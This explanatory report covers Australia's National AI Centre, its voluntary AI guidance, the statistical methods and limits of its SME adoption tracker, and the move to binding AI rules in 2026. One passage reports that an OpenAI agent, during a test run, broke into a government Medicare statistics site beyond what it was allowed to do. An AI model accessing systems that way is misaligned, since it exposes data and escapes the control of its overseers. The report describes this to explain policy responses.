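# Australia's National AI Centre, its AI adoption tracker and the Responsible AI Index

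## What the National AI Centre is and how its job has changed

The National AI Centre (NAIC) is the Australian Government body that publishes guidance for organisations on artificial intelligence (AI) and commissions surveys of how they use it. It is part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (DISR) and works mainly with small and medium enterprises (SMEs), not-for-profits, social enterprises and First Nations businesses. It runs the AI adoption tracker, a public dashboard of AI use in SMEs based on a monthly survey. It also sponsors the Responsible AI Index, which scores organisations out of 100 for the steps they take to keep AI safe, fair, explainable and accountable.

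The National AI Centre says its focus is practical uptake. It wants organisations to move from curiosity about AI to experiments, and then to uses that add value. It offers guidance, templates, case studies and training, and connects businesses with Australian AI suppliers.

All of this is advice, and a firm that ignores it breaks no rule by doing so. The centre does not regulate AI, license products or test models. Firms must still obey privacy, consumer and anti-discrimination law, but regulators and courts enforce those laws, not the centre. *Keep Australians safe*, a chapter of the government's December 2025 National AI Plan from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, confirms that each agency remains responsible for AI harms in its own field. The Therapeutic Goods Administration, for instance, oversees AI in medical device software.

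### From the science agency to the department

The centre started in 2021 within Data61, the data and digital arm of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. In *Launch of National Artificial Intelligence Centre to back Australia's AI future*, the then science minister, Melissa Price, described the centre as one part of the AI Action Plan, which had a total budget of A$124.1 million. The centre's first director, Stela Solar, came from Microsoft, where she had been global director for AI sales and strategy.

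At that point, the centre's job was largely to build an industry. CSIRO planned for it to coordinate the country's AI expertise, act as a contact point for international partners and draw investment into local research. Price spoke of Australians as developers of the technology and of attracting specialists from abroad. Helping small businesses that wanted to try AI was one of many tasks in the original brief.

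The centre pursues another item, responsible AI, through an alliance called the Responsible AI Network. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *About the network* lists seven "pillars" (law, standards, principles, governance, leadership, technology and design) and ten "knowledge partners". Some partners are industry associations, such as the Tech Council of Australia and the Australian Industry Group. Others do research, including Data61, the non-profit Gradient Institute and the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney. Standards Australia, the Ethics Centre and the Governance Institute are also partners. None of the ten is a union or consumer group. The partners hold webinars with the centre and supply some of the reports and tools that it passes on to businesses.

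The government's 2024–25 budget set aside A$21.6 million for changes to the centre and a new AI advisory body, according to Startup Daily's *Albanese government scraps AI advisory board plan* (2025). iTnews, in *"Reshaped" National AI Centre to be run by ex-Microsoft Australia CTO*, reported the whole amount, spread over four years, as money to "reshape" the centre under DISR. Neither outlet gave the centre's intended share. The centre moved to DISR on 1 July 2024, according to CSIRO's *The National AI Centre has moved*.

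Lee Hickin became director in 2025. He too came from Microsoft, where he was chief technology officer for Australia and then AI technology and policy lead for Asia. iTnews wrote that he would oversee the centre's development of AI policy, which probably overstates the role. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' organisation chart of 2 February 2026 shows the centre as its own unit and places the AI policy and AI governance branches in a separate division. The centre writes guidance. It wrote the Voluntary AI Safety Standard of September 2024, which has ten guardrails, and the Guidance for AI Adoption, which replaced the standard in October 2025.

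The government never set up the advisory body. It had intended the body to offer independent advice from industry, academia and civil society, and to build on the work of a temporary expert group that had advised on mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI. In December 2025 Startup Daily, citing the news site InnovationAus, reported that DISR had said in answer to a senator's question that appointments to the body "will not proceed". The department would rely on existing mechanisms, targeted consultations and a new AI Safety Institute. A spokesperson for the industry minister, Tim Ayres, called this approach "more dynamic and responsible".

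Alex Hawke, the opposition's industry spokesman, complained that business had lost a body meant to connect it with government. David Pocock, an independent senator, by contrast accused the government of "basically giving us industry lines" and urged ministers to listen more to independent researchers and civil society. Both complaints have some merit, because the Safety Institute has no standing panel of outside experts and belongs to the same department as the centre and the policy branches. Without the advisory body, outsiders advise when ministers or officials choose to consult them.

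### The National AI Plan and AI.gov.au

The National AI Plan, which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources published on 2 December 2025, gives the centre a more clearly defined job than it had at CSIRO. The plan's chapter on adoption, *Spread the benefits*, describes the centre as the government's lead body for helping industry gain from AI. The government also moved the A$17 million AI Adopt Program into the centre's remit. The program funds AI Adopt centres, which give SMEs consultations, training and tools. ChannelLife Australia reported that there were four of them. Most of the National AI Centre's other work is publishing material, which depends on businesses choosing to read it, so the program matters as a way to reach firms individually.

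The plan also includes smaller tasks. The centre is to work with Infoxchange, which helps not-for-profits with technology, to produce templates and training for charities, and with professional associations and unions on AI courses. It promised to build a single website for its guidance, training and examples.

That website, AI.gov.au, opened in May 2026. In *A new front door for AI in Australia*, Hickin (2026) wrote that people had told the centre one of their biggest obstacles was uncertainty about how much governance AI needs. He wrote that the site was meant to give Australians clarity and confidence about the risks and uses of AI, and to condense a confusing mass of advice into tools people can apply. One of the AI Adopt projects, a consortium called the Safe AI Adoption Model, contributed content and ideas. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources moved the centre's existing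 material to the site, including the Guidance for AI Adoption, the adoption tracker, a directory of Australian AI businesses and a guide to labelling AI-generated content. The first release is aimed at SMEs and not-for-profits. The National AI Centre has since used the site's blog to tell readers about a phone line for AI questions and to give advice on using AI at tax time.

### The AI Safety Institute and the Office of AI

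The AI Safety Institute, another part of DISR, is responsible for testing models, and the government earmarked A$29.9 million for it. Its *About us* page lists three goals: to analyse and test new AI models and applications, to support regulators and agencies as risks emerge, and to shape safe development and international governance in Australia's interests. The institute employs technical specialists, takes part in joint tests with other countries' institutes and has agreements with leading AI laboratories.

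In a planning brief, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) expected the institute's in-house testing of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, to be operational by 30 April 2026. Testing has since begun. Shepparton News reported that the institute was testing models under Kate Conroy, who became its general manager in May, and Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, said in a speech that it was already testing the most powerful ones.

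The institute is meant to study AI risks, and the centre is meant to turn the findings into advice that businesses can follow. In an early example, the centre used its blog to present the institute's research on what can go wrong when AI agents (systems that act on their own to reach a goal) deal with one another. Neither body enforces the law. The institute can give a regulator technical evidence, but the regulator decides whether to act.

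The newest body is the Office of AI, in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The department's *Office of AI* dates it to 15 July 2026 and describes its job as coordinating the design and legislation of new Australian standards for AI. *AI in Australia's interests*, by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, sets out what the standards should require. Operators of large data centres would have to underwrite their own new power supply, pay their full share of grid connection costs and use water efficiently. No company should train AI on Australian creative works without the artist's control. The government expects to legislate in early 2027.

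Little of that affects a shop or a charity that wants to use a chatbot. But in *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026), Baker McKenzie expects the standards to guide responsible use of AI as well, and sees them as a shift away from the December plan's preference for voluntary guidance. If the legislation does cover responsible use, the centre will have to explain to small businesses which practices the law requires and which remain optional.

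So far there is no sign that the Office has changed the centre's place, staff or budget. Albanese and colleagues did not mention the centre when they announced the Office, nor does the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet in its description of the Office's work. The centre had its own entry on the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' February organisation chart and in its *Portfolio functional directory* (2026) of 10 April, but both documents predate the Office, so they cannot rule out a later change.

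### Counting AI companies and surveying everyone else

Besides giving advice, the centre gathers data on the country's AI industry. *Australia's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (Bratanova, Hajkowicz and colleagues, 2025), a report it produced with CSIRO in June 2025, identified 1,533 AI companies with headquarters in Australia, 1,121 private and 412 public. The researchers searched company descriptions for 337 AI-related terms. Their two main sources were Crunchbase, a business database, and the reports of companies on the Australian stock exchange. They added names from other databases, media reports and job advertisements, then checked the data with AI tools and manual review. A company counted if it publicly described itself as developing AI or as building AI into its products, services or operations.

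The second half of that definition covers firms that few people would call AI companies. Of the 412 public companies, the largest group (82) is in energy, raw materials and utilities, a category that includes mining. Bratanova and colleagues acknowledge that what companies write about themselves can be unreliable. Some mention AI to attract investors while doing little with it, and others keep quiet to protect their intellectual property. They call the 1,533 a sample and do not claim it is statistically representative.

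The number also can't be used to measure how fast the industry has grown. CSIRO's *Australia's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2023) counted 544 businesses, but it included only those whose core products or services were explicitly about AI. More than 1,000 companies were new to the 2025 list, yet only 110 of the private ones were founded in 2023 or 2024, so most of the newcomers were probably existing firms that had adopted AI or that the wider search had found.

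A list of self-declared AI companies also doesn't show how many ordinary businesses use AI. Measuring that requires surveys, and the results depend heavily on who is asked. Bratanova and colleagues gathered adoption rates of 37% among SMEs, 52% among businesses surveyed by the Australian Industry Group, and 90% among respondents to a Governance Institute of Australia survey. The rates differ partly because large firms use AI more than small ones do. Differences in how the surveys found respondents and worded questions probably explain some of the remaining variation.

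The 37% came from Fifth Quadrant, a private research firm. Both of the centre's regular measurements depend on the firm, which runs the tracker's monthly survey and produces and co-owns the Responsible AI Index. It finds respondents for both surveys through online panels. The government used Fifth Quadrant's figures in the National AI Plan to describe the gap in AI use between city and regional businesses.

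An online panel is a group of people who have agreed to answer surveys, usually for a small reward. To survey businesses, a research firm typically invites panel members who own or manage one, asks about its size and industry, and stops accepting businesses of each type once it has enough. It can then weight the answers, counting some respondents more than others, so that the mix of businesses matches the real one. This method is quick and cheap enough to make a monthly survey practical.

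In a random sample, by contrast, the researcher draws names from a list of all businesses, so that each has a known chance of selection, which justifies a margin of error. For a share *p* and a sample of *n* businesses, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 400 businesses and a share near one half, the margin is about 5 percentage points either way.

People can apply the same formula to 400 panel members, but it leaves out the error that comes from who joins a panel. Weighting can correct for a shortage of builders or of firms in Western Australia, because official statistics show how many of each there are, but not for a trait that nobody has counted, such as ease with new software. An owner who fills in surveys online may well be more likely to have tried an AI tool than one who still keeps the accounts on paper. If so, the panel will overstate how many businesses use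 AI, however many people answer. If the bias stays roughly constant from month to month, the trend will be more reliable than the level.

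## The voluntary guidance, from ten guardrails to six practices

The centre's guidance grew out of Australia's AI Ethics Principles, eight voluntary principles that the government published in 2019. They cover human and environmental wellbeing, human-centred values, fairness, privacy and security, reliability and safety, transparency, accountability, and contestability, meaning that people can challenge what a system does to them. A manager can agree with all eight and still not know how to check whether a hiring tool is fair. In 2023 the centre and Gradient Institute published *Implementing Australia's AI Ethics Principles*, which matched the principles with a selection of practices for organisations to choose from, such as impact assessments, pilot studies and staff training.

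The Voluntary AI Safety Standard of September 2024 was more systematic. According to the Australian Government's *Introduction to the standard*, organisations were taking inconsistent approaches and found it hard to know what they needed to do. The standard focused on deployers, the organisations that use an AI system to provide a product or service. Most Australian businesses that use AI are deployers, and the government had heard that they needed the most help. The government left the more complex guidance for developers, who build the models and systems, to the next version.

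The standard also gave firms a way to prepare for legislation. The government was then working on mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, and it aligned the first nine voluntary guardrails closely with the proposed mandatory ones.

### Six practices in two versions

The centre began work on a new version in late 2024. Technical experts and firms well advanced with AI valued the standard as a benchmark, according to the National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025). Most others in industry wanted something shorter and easier to act on, especially for SMEs. The new guidance has six practices: decide who is accountable, understand impacts and plan accordingly, measure and manage risks, share essential information, test and monitor, and maintain human control.

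The guidance comes in two versions. Foundations, for organisations in the early stages of using AI, is about ten pages long and divides its advice into 13 actions for "getting started" and 17 "next steps". The National AI Centre advises organisations to start on all six practices and add more as their use of AI grows. The implementation guidance, for governance professionals and technical experts, is about 50 pages long and follows international standards more closely.

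With the guidance, the National AI Centre provides a screening tool for deciding how much oversight a particular use needs, a template for an AI policy and a template for an AI register (an inventory of an organisation's AI systems).

The implementation guidance also covers developers. The centre asks developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, to run safety evaluations that become more demanding as the models become more capable. The evaluations could test whether a model can help with hacking or reveal information about chemical, biological or nuclear threats. The centre also asks developers to disclose known limitations, test results and sources of training data to the organisations that use their systems.

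### Where the guardrails went

The centre says it carried every practice in the standard over into the implementation guidance. As evidence it supplies a crosswalk, a table that pairs each numbered item in the standard with items in the new text. Grouped by guardrail, the pairings look like this:

| Guardrail of 2024, in plain words | Main place in the 2025 guidance |
|---|---|
| 1. Set up and publish a process for who answers for AI, including staff skills and legal compliance | Practice 1, accountability |
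| 2. Identify risks and reduce them | Practice 3, risks |
| 3. Protect AI systems and manage the quality and origin of data | Practice 5, testing and monitoring |
| 4. Test systems before use and monitor them afterwards | Practice 5, testing and monitoring |
| 5. Make sure people can oversee a system and step in | Practices 1 and 5 |
| 6. Tell people when AI makes decisions, talks to them or creates content | Practice 4, information |
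| 7. Let people challenge how AI has affected them | Practice 2, impacts |
| 8. Share information with other organisations in the supply chain | Practice 4, information |
| 9. Keep records that let outsiders check compliance | Practice 4, mainly the AI register |
| 10. Consult the people affected, with attention to safety, diversity, inclusion and fairness | Practice 2, impacts |

None of the fifth guardrail's eight items leads to practice 6, maintain human control, even though that practice is the natural match. They lead to advice on naming accountable people, dividing responsibility with suppliers and planning oversight before launch. Only two entries in the crosswalk lead to practice 6, both to the same item, so most of that practice appears to be new, including the advice on how to retire an AI system and keep essential work going without it. No entry leads to the safety evaluations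 for general-purpose models either, which fits the extension to developers.

The crosswalk isn't accurate enough to prove that the centre kept everything in the standard. More than 20 entries refer to item numbers that do not exist in the published guidance, including all 12 entries for the sixth guardrail. The centre probably renumbered the text after it made the table, because much of the missing content appears under other numbers. Two more entries refer to a passage on record keeping in the introduction, which has no such passage. A firm that built its procedures on the standard will have to match some items by hand.

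Firms had also asked for help with watermarks and other ways to identify AI-generated content. For this, the implementation guidance refers readers to a separate guide from the centre. That guide distinguishes labels, such as a caption or a spoken notice, from watermarks, which embed information about a picture or recording in the content itself and may be invisible.

The six practices include little guidance written for a business that wants to let an AI agent place orders or answer email. Foundations has one line telling organisations to set up risk processes that account for how agents differ from other software, but it doesn't explain the differences. The centre has since covered agents on its blog.

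### A retailer's chatbot

Suppose a homewares retailer with 30 staff buys a chatbot from a software company to answer questions on its website. The retailer is the deployer, and the software company is the developer.

The owner decides who is accountable by taking charge of AI in general and putting the customer service manager in charge of the chatbot. They agree with the supplier on who fixes wrong answers and who gives notice when the model changes. The results are a short AI policy naming both people, based on the centre's template, and a contract clause on the supplier's responsibilities.

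The manager then records possible harms in an impact assessment of perhaps a page: customers could get wrong information about refunds, people who use screen readers might find the chat window unusable, and staff could end up with all the difficult calls. Customers also need a way to complain to someone who can fix a mistake, so the retailer adds an email address to the chat window and keeps a log of complaints.

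The centre uses a chatbot as its own example of risk. It considers a chatbot low risk if it answers simple questions during business hours, when an employee can monitor it. The risk grows if the chatbot runs around the clock without oversight and answers harder questions. The retailer therefore starts by running its chatbot only during opening hours and limits it to questions about stock, delivery and returns. For now, it does not let the chatbot look up orders, because the centre treats the use of personal information as a sign of higher risk. The retailer files the completed screening form with a list of risks and controls.

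For the retailer, sharing essential information means telling customers at the start of each chat that they are talking to AI, and entering the chatbot in the AI register. The implementation guidance lists 11 kinds of information for a register, from the system's purpose to its review dates. One is the data used to train and test the system, which the retailer can learn only from the supplier. If the supplier refuses to provide this information, the register should record the refusal.

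Before launch, the manager asks the supplier for proof of testing and then runs a separate test, which might be 50 questions from old customer emails, with a rule that the chatbot cannot launch if it gets any refund question wrong. Staff also try to trick the chatbot into promising discounts. The manager files the results with a signed decision to launch, and repeats the test every month and after each update from the supplier.

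Finally, customers can ask for a person at any point. The manager can switch the chatbot off, and the phone line stays open in case that happens. The retailer writes a page of instructions on when staff should step in and records who has had the training.

A careful manager could probably do all this in a few days without hiring a specialist. The weak point is the supplier, whose cooperation the retailer needs to divide responsibility, complete the register and see proof of testing. A small customer has little power to insist on it.

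### What "voluntary" means

The retailer does not send these records to the centre, and no agency inspects them or certifies that a firm follows the six practices. A firm that wants a certificate can pay a private auditor to assess it against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. The centre aligned its guidance with that standard.

Existing law still applies. If the chatbot wrongly tells a customer that she cannot return a faulty kettle, the retailer may have misled her under the Australian Consumer Law. If a hiring tool rejects applicants because of their age or disability, anti-discrimination law applies. The National AI Centre's list of relevant laws also includes negligence, defamation, workplace safety law and company directors' duty to act with care and diligence.

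Australian privacy law has allowed people to sue over serious invasions of privacy since June 2025, and from 10 December 2026 it will require organisations to be open about some kinds of automated decision. The Privacy Act exempts most businesses with a turnover of A$3 million or less, though a retailer with 30 staff probably has a higher turnover than that.

Following the guidance does not make a company immune from any of these laws, but good records could help the company show that it took reasonable care.

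### The mandatory guardrails of 2024

The government proposed the mandatory guardrails in September 2024, the same month as the voluntary standard. They would have applied to organisations that develop or deploy AI in high-risk settings. The main difference was the tenth guardrail, which is stakeholder consultation in the voluntary standard but was conformity assessment in the mandatory version. Organisations would have had to demonstrate that they complied.

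In an interim report in August 2025, the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended against the proposed mandatory guardrails. It preferred existing laws that apply regardless of technology, to avoid discouraging innovation, according to the law firm White & Case's *Australian AI Update* (2026). The government had still not introduced the guardrails when the centre launched the six practices that October, Dudley-Nicholson reported in *AI guidance refresh as industry awaits national plan* (2025). The government dropped them in the National AI Plan in December "after pushback", according to the online *Australian AI Governance Atlas*. In the plan, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources promised targeted laws where new harms called for them.

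Supporters of this approach argue that much of the law already works and that Parliament can fill the gaps. Charlton gave the example of the government's move to ban "nudify" apps, which produce fake nude images of real people. At the October launch, Simon Newcomb, a partner at the law firm Clayton Utz, warned that too many restrictions could stifle innovation when existing laws already covered some of the dangers. But Dudley-Nicholson also quoted him as saying that uncertainty about future rules was slowing investment. Either clear binding rules or a firm decision against them would resolve that uncertainty.

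The case for binding rules is largely that existing law mostly applies after the harm is done. The centre warns that a biased hiring tool could reject hundreds of qualified applicants before anyone notices. Each applicant would then have to suspect discrimination and prove it. A compulsory test could catch the fault before launch. Voluntary testing could too, but only at firms that do it. The centre's guidance cites the Responsible AI Index, in which 78% of respondents agreed with statements about ethical AI but only 29% had implemented the relevant practices.

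For hiring, lending and similar decisions, the argument for binding rules is stronger than the argument for voluntary guidance, because the people who bear the risk have no say in which software a firm uses or how well the firm tests it. The argument for binding rules is much weaker for the retailer's chatbot. Most of the chatbot's mistakes would be easy to fix, consumer law already covers the worst of them, and the 2024 proposal would probably not have applied to the retailer.

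### The turn to binding rules in 2026

In July 2026 the government announced national AI standards that are to have the force of law. White & Case concluded from them that the government now thinks AI needs its own regulation. At that stage, though, the standards were mostly about data centres and creative works, which the six practices barely cover. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Meeting of National Cabinet* (2026) records that federal, state and territory leaders later discussed the laws and agreed on the need to manage the energy, water and land that large data centres use.

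The consumer safety priorities that ministers announced later in July are closer to the centre's work. *AI Consumer safety priorities* (Rowland, Wells and colleagues) promises a digital duty of care, which would require AI companies to build in safety and act on potential harms in advance. The ministers also promised to examine consumer law on AI agents that shop for people and on retailers that use surveillance to set prices. The law firm Lander & Rogers thinks the duty of care could be a significant new obligation for any business that offers AI-powered services to the public. If the duty extends that far, the retailer's impact assessment and risk controls would become evidence that it had met a legal duty.

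By then an OpenAI agent had already broken into a government website for Medicare statistics, although the government did not yet know. The agent gained access in June, during a test run that involved research into public spending on medicines. Mitchell (2026), in *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach*, reports that OpenAI said the agent had reached aggregate health statistics and file names, and that the company had no indication that the agent had accessed patients' personal details. OpenAI learned of the breach in August but did not tell the government until mid-September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a blog post that draws on Guardian reporting.

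The centre had warned of something like this in October 2025, when it said that a general-purpose chatbot able to write code could "autonomously hack into critical systems". It also asked organisations to report serious incidents to regulators or the public "in a reasonable timeframe", but this advice was voluntary and placed no obligation on OpenAI.

On 10 November Albanese announced safeguards that would be mandatory for AI companies operating in Australia (The Straits Times, *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards*, 2026). *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) lists six obligations. Companies would have to maintain security controls at every stage, identify and reduce major risks, notify the government of cybersecurity incidents, allow independent assessment of their models, publish their safety frameworks and adapt as the rules change.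 The new AI safety regulator is still only planned, although the article describes it as already established. The government intends to include the safeguards in the AI legislation due in 2027.

Most of these obligations have a voluntary counterpart in the guidance, but the legal versions would be stricter. For example, the centre asks developers of general-purpose systems to have their tests independently reviewed, but lets them do the review internally. Under the November plan, the AI Safety Institute would assess the models and the regulator could impose "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A duty to notify the government rapidly would replace the guidance's "reasonable timeframe".

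The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the breach, though several commit it only to consider a measure. One such measure is a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by a model they developed. The AI researcher Toby Walsh wants criminal liability for the people in charge because he thinks AI companies are too rich for fines to deter them. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people capable of testing the models. Bot Mutiny noted that Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether the June breach would have broken the proposed laws.

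The November plan would turn much of the guidance's advice to developers into law and leave its advice to deployers largely unchanged. The retailer could still benefit, because its supplier could more easily produce proof of testing if the institute had assessed the underlying model. How much easier depends on which firms the legislation defines as AI companies. In the centre's guidance, a firm that builds a chatbot on someone else's model is a developer. If the legislation uses a similar definition, the retailer's supplier will have legal duties of its own. If it covers only the makers of the most advanced models, the supplier's work on the chatbot will still be covered only by voluntary guidance and existing law.

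## The AI adoption tracker and what it measures

The National AI Centre uses the AI adoption tracker to follow how many small and medium enterprises (SMEs) use AI, what they use it for and why others don't use it. Its most quoted figure is that 43% of SMEs had adopted AI in the quarter to February 2026. That figure almost certainly includes firms that only plan to use AI. The Australian Bureau of Statistics, which surveyed a random sample of businesses, estimated adoption at 12% for the 2024–25 financial year.

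### How the survey works

Fifth Quadrant has run the survey every month since May 2024. According to the National AI Centre's *How we collect data on AI adoption*, the company uses online panels to collect 400 completed surveys a month from owners and decision-makers in businesses with up to 500 employees. Different businesses may answer each month, so the tracker follows SMEs as a group and can't show how any one business changes. Fifth Quadrant weights the answers by industry, location and number of employees. The centre publishes industry results only by quarter and withholds any result based on fewer than 10 data points.

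The survey defines AI as technology that lets computers and machines "simulate intelligent behaviour", such as recognising patterns, making decisions and solving problems. That clearly covers ChatGPT, but it could also cover a spam filter or the fraud checks in a payment system, and each respondent has to decide whether to count those.

The main question asks which statement best describes the organisation's use of AI. There are seven possible answers:

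1. It uses AI broadly across the business.
2. It uses AI in a limited part of the business.
3. It is in the process of implementing AI.
4. It intends to implement AI within 12 months.
5. It does not intend to do so within 12 months.
6. It is not aware of how to use AI in the business.
7. Don't know.

Other questions cover particular applications, attitudes to AI, safeguards and business outcomes. The outcomes question measures what owners expect of AI, and reveals little about what they have gained from it. It asks whether AI *can* help a business achieve results such as higher revenue or better quality control, so a firm that has never used AI can answer "definitely". The answers are easy to misreport as actual gains. Ayres, in *Australian AI Adoption Tracker report shows business harnessing AI*, described 22% of businesses as already seeing faster decisions.

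### Which answers count as adoption

The centre doesn't say in its method notes which of the seven answers count towards the headline rate, but the published results suggest that the first four do. For July to September 2024, McMahon (2025) of Fifth Quadrant reported that 35% of SMEs were adopting AI, 42% had no plans to and 23% were unaware of how they might use it. Those shares add up to 100%, so firms that intended to start within a year were not reported separately. Because these firms had plans, they are probably in the 35%.

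The centre also asks firms about safeguards only if they chose one of the first four answers. *AI adoption insights* (Saadeldin, 2026), the centre's review of the quarter to February 2026, uses "adopters" to mean businesses that are "currently using or planning to use AI".

A weaker source, *AI is arriving at work faster than many Australian businesses are ready*, is a student assignment based on figures copied by hand from the dashboard in June 2026. In its data, 61.7% of responses across all months came from firms that did not intend to use AI or were not aware of it. The remaining 38% or so is close to the headline rate.

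The 43% most likely includes SMEs that are setting up AI or expect to within a year, as well as those already using it, so the share using it now must be lower.

### The results since 2024

| Quarter | Adopting AI | Not aware of how to use it | No plans to adopt | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 35% | 23% | 42% | McMahon |
| October–December 2024 | 40% | 21% | 38% | MLex |
| September–November 2025 | 45% | 17% | not given | Saadeldin |
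| December 2025–February 2026 | 43% | 19% | not given | Saadeldin |

The figures for late 2024 come from MLex's *AI adoption by SMEs reveals 'positive trend,' Australian government says* (2025). Ayres gave an adoption rate of 41%, apparently for the same quarter, since he also reported that 21% of firms were unaware of how to use AI. In February 2026 alone, the adoption rate was 44%. Dynamic Business' *Letting AI act for you?*, dated 21 October 2026, still quoted the quarter to February.

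Few firms use AI throughout the business. Andrew Leigh, an assistant minister, wrote in Startup Daily that 7% of SMEs say they make broad use of AI (*Only 7% of Australian businesses broadly use AI. That should worry us*, 2026). Leigh named no source, but the wording matches the first answer option in the tracker. In a month's sample, 7% is 28 firms.

Saadeldin reported that broad use had reached its highest level in seven months while limited use was declining, and concluded that firms that have committed to AI are "doubling down". The tracker doesn't follow the same firms over time, so it can't show whether this is true. The rise in broad use could equally come from new adopters who used AI broadly from the start, or from a different mix of respondents.

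AI adoption varies widely by industry. In the quarter to February 2026, more than half of businesses in services and in health and education were adopting AI, compared with fewer than 30% in construction and agriculture. Adoption in agriculture has been low from the start, with McMahon reporting a rate of 6% in the third quarter of 2024.

The middle of the ranking is less stable. McMahon listed manufacturing among the leaders in that quarter, at 45%. Two quarters later, the centre's summary, reposted as Brighten's *AI adoption in Australian businesses for 2025 Q1*, grouped manufacturing with construction and agriculture as industries where more firms were unaware of the value of AI. Manufacturers may not have changed much in those six months. The tracker splits about 1,200 responses a quarter among eight industry groups, an average of 150 each, so a group's rate can easily move several points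 by chance.

### Reasons for holding back, and safeguards

Among firms that don't intend to use AI, about 65% gave a reason that the centre classes as trust, and 54% said AI was not relevant to their business. Firms could evidently give more than one reason. The trust category combines distrust of AI's decisions with a strong preference for keeping people in control. An owner who enjoys dealing with customers personally might choose the second without distrusting AI. The centre doesn't give separate figures for the two, so lack of relevance could be the most common single reason, although Saadeldin calls trust the dominant barrier.

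Saadeldin lists not knowing how to use AI as a third barrier, at 19%. That figure is a share of all SMEs and appears to come from the sixth answer to the main question, so it isn't comparable with the percentages for the other two barriers.

On relevance, the centre proposes showing owners what AI does in businesses like theirs. National Australia Bank's survey report *Beyond the Hype* (2026) offers some support for this, as 32% of SMEs said a working example from a similar business would encourage them. However, none of the eight industries in the bank's breakdown reached 32%, which is puzzling.

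The most common safeguard is checking AI output before it affects customers, which about half of current users do. Far fewer tell customers how they use AI or have a process for complaints, so the homewares retailer in the earlier example would be unusual in doing both. Firms report these practices themselves, and nobody checks their answers. The Responsible AI Index covers similar steps in more depth, but its results describe a different population: AI-using organisations with 20 or more staff.

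### Signs that the questionnaire changed

Some of the 2026 results can't have come from the centre's published questions. The list has no question about why a firm doesn't intend to use AI, and its nine applications don't include cybersecurity or AI agents, though Saadeldin reports on both. Among current and planned users, the figure was 48% for cybersecurity and threat detection, and 54% each for content generation and data analytics. The closest items on the list are fraud detection, a generative AI assistant and predictive analytics.

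Fifth Quadrant must have added or reworded questions at some point, though the centre's notes mention no change. Mid-2025 is a reasonable guess, because the monthly chart in the centre's review starts in July 2025, but the centre may have chosen to show only recent months. The notes give the number of survey questions as four but list five. The extra question is probably the one on safeguards, since the centre launched a dashboard on responsible AI with its results for early 2025.

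The new questionnaire probably kept the main question, because the 2026 results still distinguish broad from limited use. If the question's wording or place in the survey changed, that could explain part of the rise from 40% in late 2024 to 45% a year later.

### How much of the movement is noise

If the 400 firms were a random sample, the 95% margin of error for February's 44% adoption rate would be about 4.9 percentage points, giving a range of roughly 39% to 49%. For a quarter, with about 1,200 firms, the margin would be about 2.8 points.

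Comparing two quarters involves the error in both. The margin for the difference between 45% and 43% is

1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55/1,200 + 0.43 × 0.57/1,200) ≈ 4.0 points.

The measured fall was 2 points, so it may well be noise. The slight dip in January and rebound in February that Saadeldin describes may well be noise too. A change between single months would have to be about 7 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The rise from 35% to 40% during 2024 is unlikely to be due to chance, as is the longer rise from 35% to 43%.

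These margins understate the survey's uncertainty, because weighting usually adds error and a panel is not a random sample.

### Why the Bureau of Statistics found 12%

In the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Characteristics of Australian Business* (2026), released on 25 June, 12% of businesses reported using AI in 2024–25, up from 1% in 2021–22. The rate was around 11% among small and micro businesses (fewer than 20 people), 22% among medium ones and 35% among large ones, according to the bureau's *Business adoption of Artificial Intelligence accelerates in 2024–25*.

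The Bureau drew a random sample of about 7,000 businesses, and 87.9% responded, which is unusually high for a business survey. The error rates in the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Characteristics of Australian Business methodology* (2026) give a margin of error of about 2 points for a common result, such as the share of businesses that innovate. Sampling error can't explain a gap of more than 20 points, so the two surveys must differ in whom they reach or what they count.

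Timing explains little of the difference. The tracker reached 45% after the Bureau's year ended on 30 June 2025, but it had already stood at 35% and then 40% in the first half of that year. The Bureau collected answers between October 2025 and February 2026, so some respondents may have misremembered what they were using months earlier. If they confused the two periods, though, they would probably have overstated their earlier use.

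**Counting planned use** almost certainly explains some of the gap, since only the tracker does so. It could explain the whole gap only if about 70% of the tracker's adopters in late 2024 were still implementing AI or merely intending to, which seems too many. NAB's survey of late 2025, which counted users and planners separately, found three users for every firm planning to start. If that ratio also held among the tracker's adopters in late 2024, about 30% of SMEs were using AI, still well over twice the Bureau's figure.

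The tracker and the Bureau also cover different businesses, though this probably isn't a large factor in the gap between their rates. The Bureau leaves out education and training, a sector with high adoption in the tracker. It also leaves out businesses without employees, which matters more because almost two-thirds of Australian businesses are self-employed or non-employing, as Leigh noted in Treasury's *AI for the underdog* (2026). The tracker can include these businesses because its smallest size group starts at zero employees. If sole traders use AI less than employers do, as the pattern by size suggests, including them would lower the tracker's rate and make the gap harder to explain.

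Sampling is a more likely explanation. The Bureau chose its businesses at random and got answers from most of them, whereas the tracker relies on online panels. Results from abroad fit this explanation. The OECD's *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (2026) describes its sample of over 2,000 SMEs as non-representative. The survey reached them through online platforms, which favoured digitally mature firms, and 61% used AI, as Inc. Arabia reported. By contrast, fewer than 20% of US firms with four or fewer employees reported using AI in a nationally representative official survey, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. The surveys also differ in their questions and countries, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

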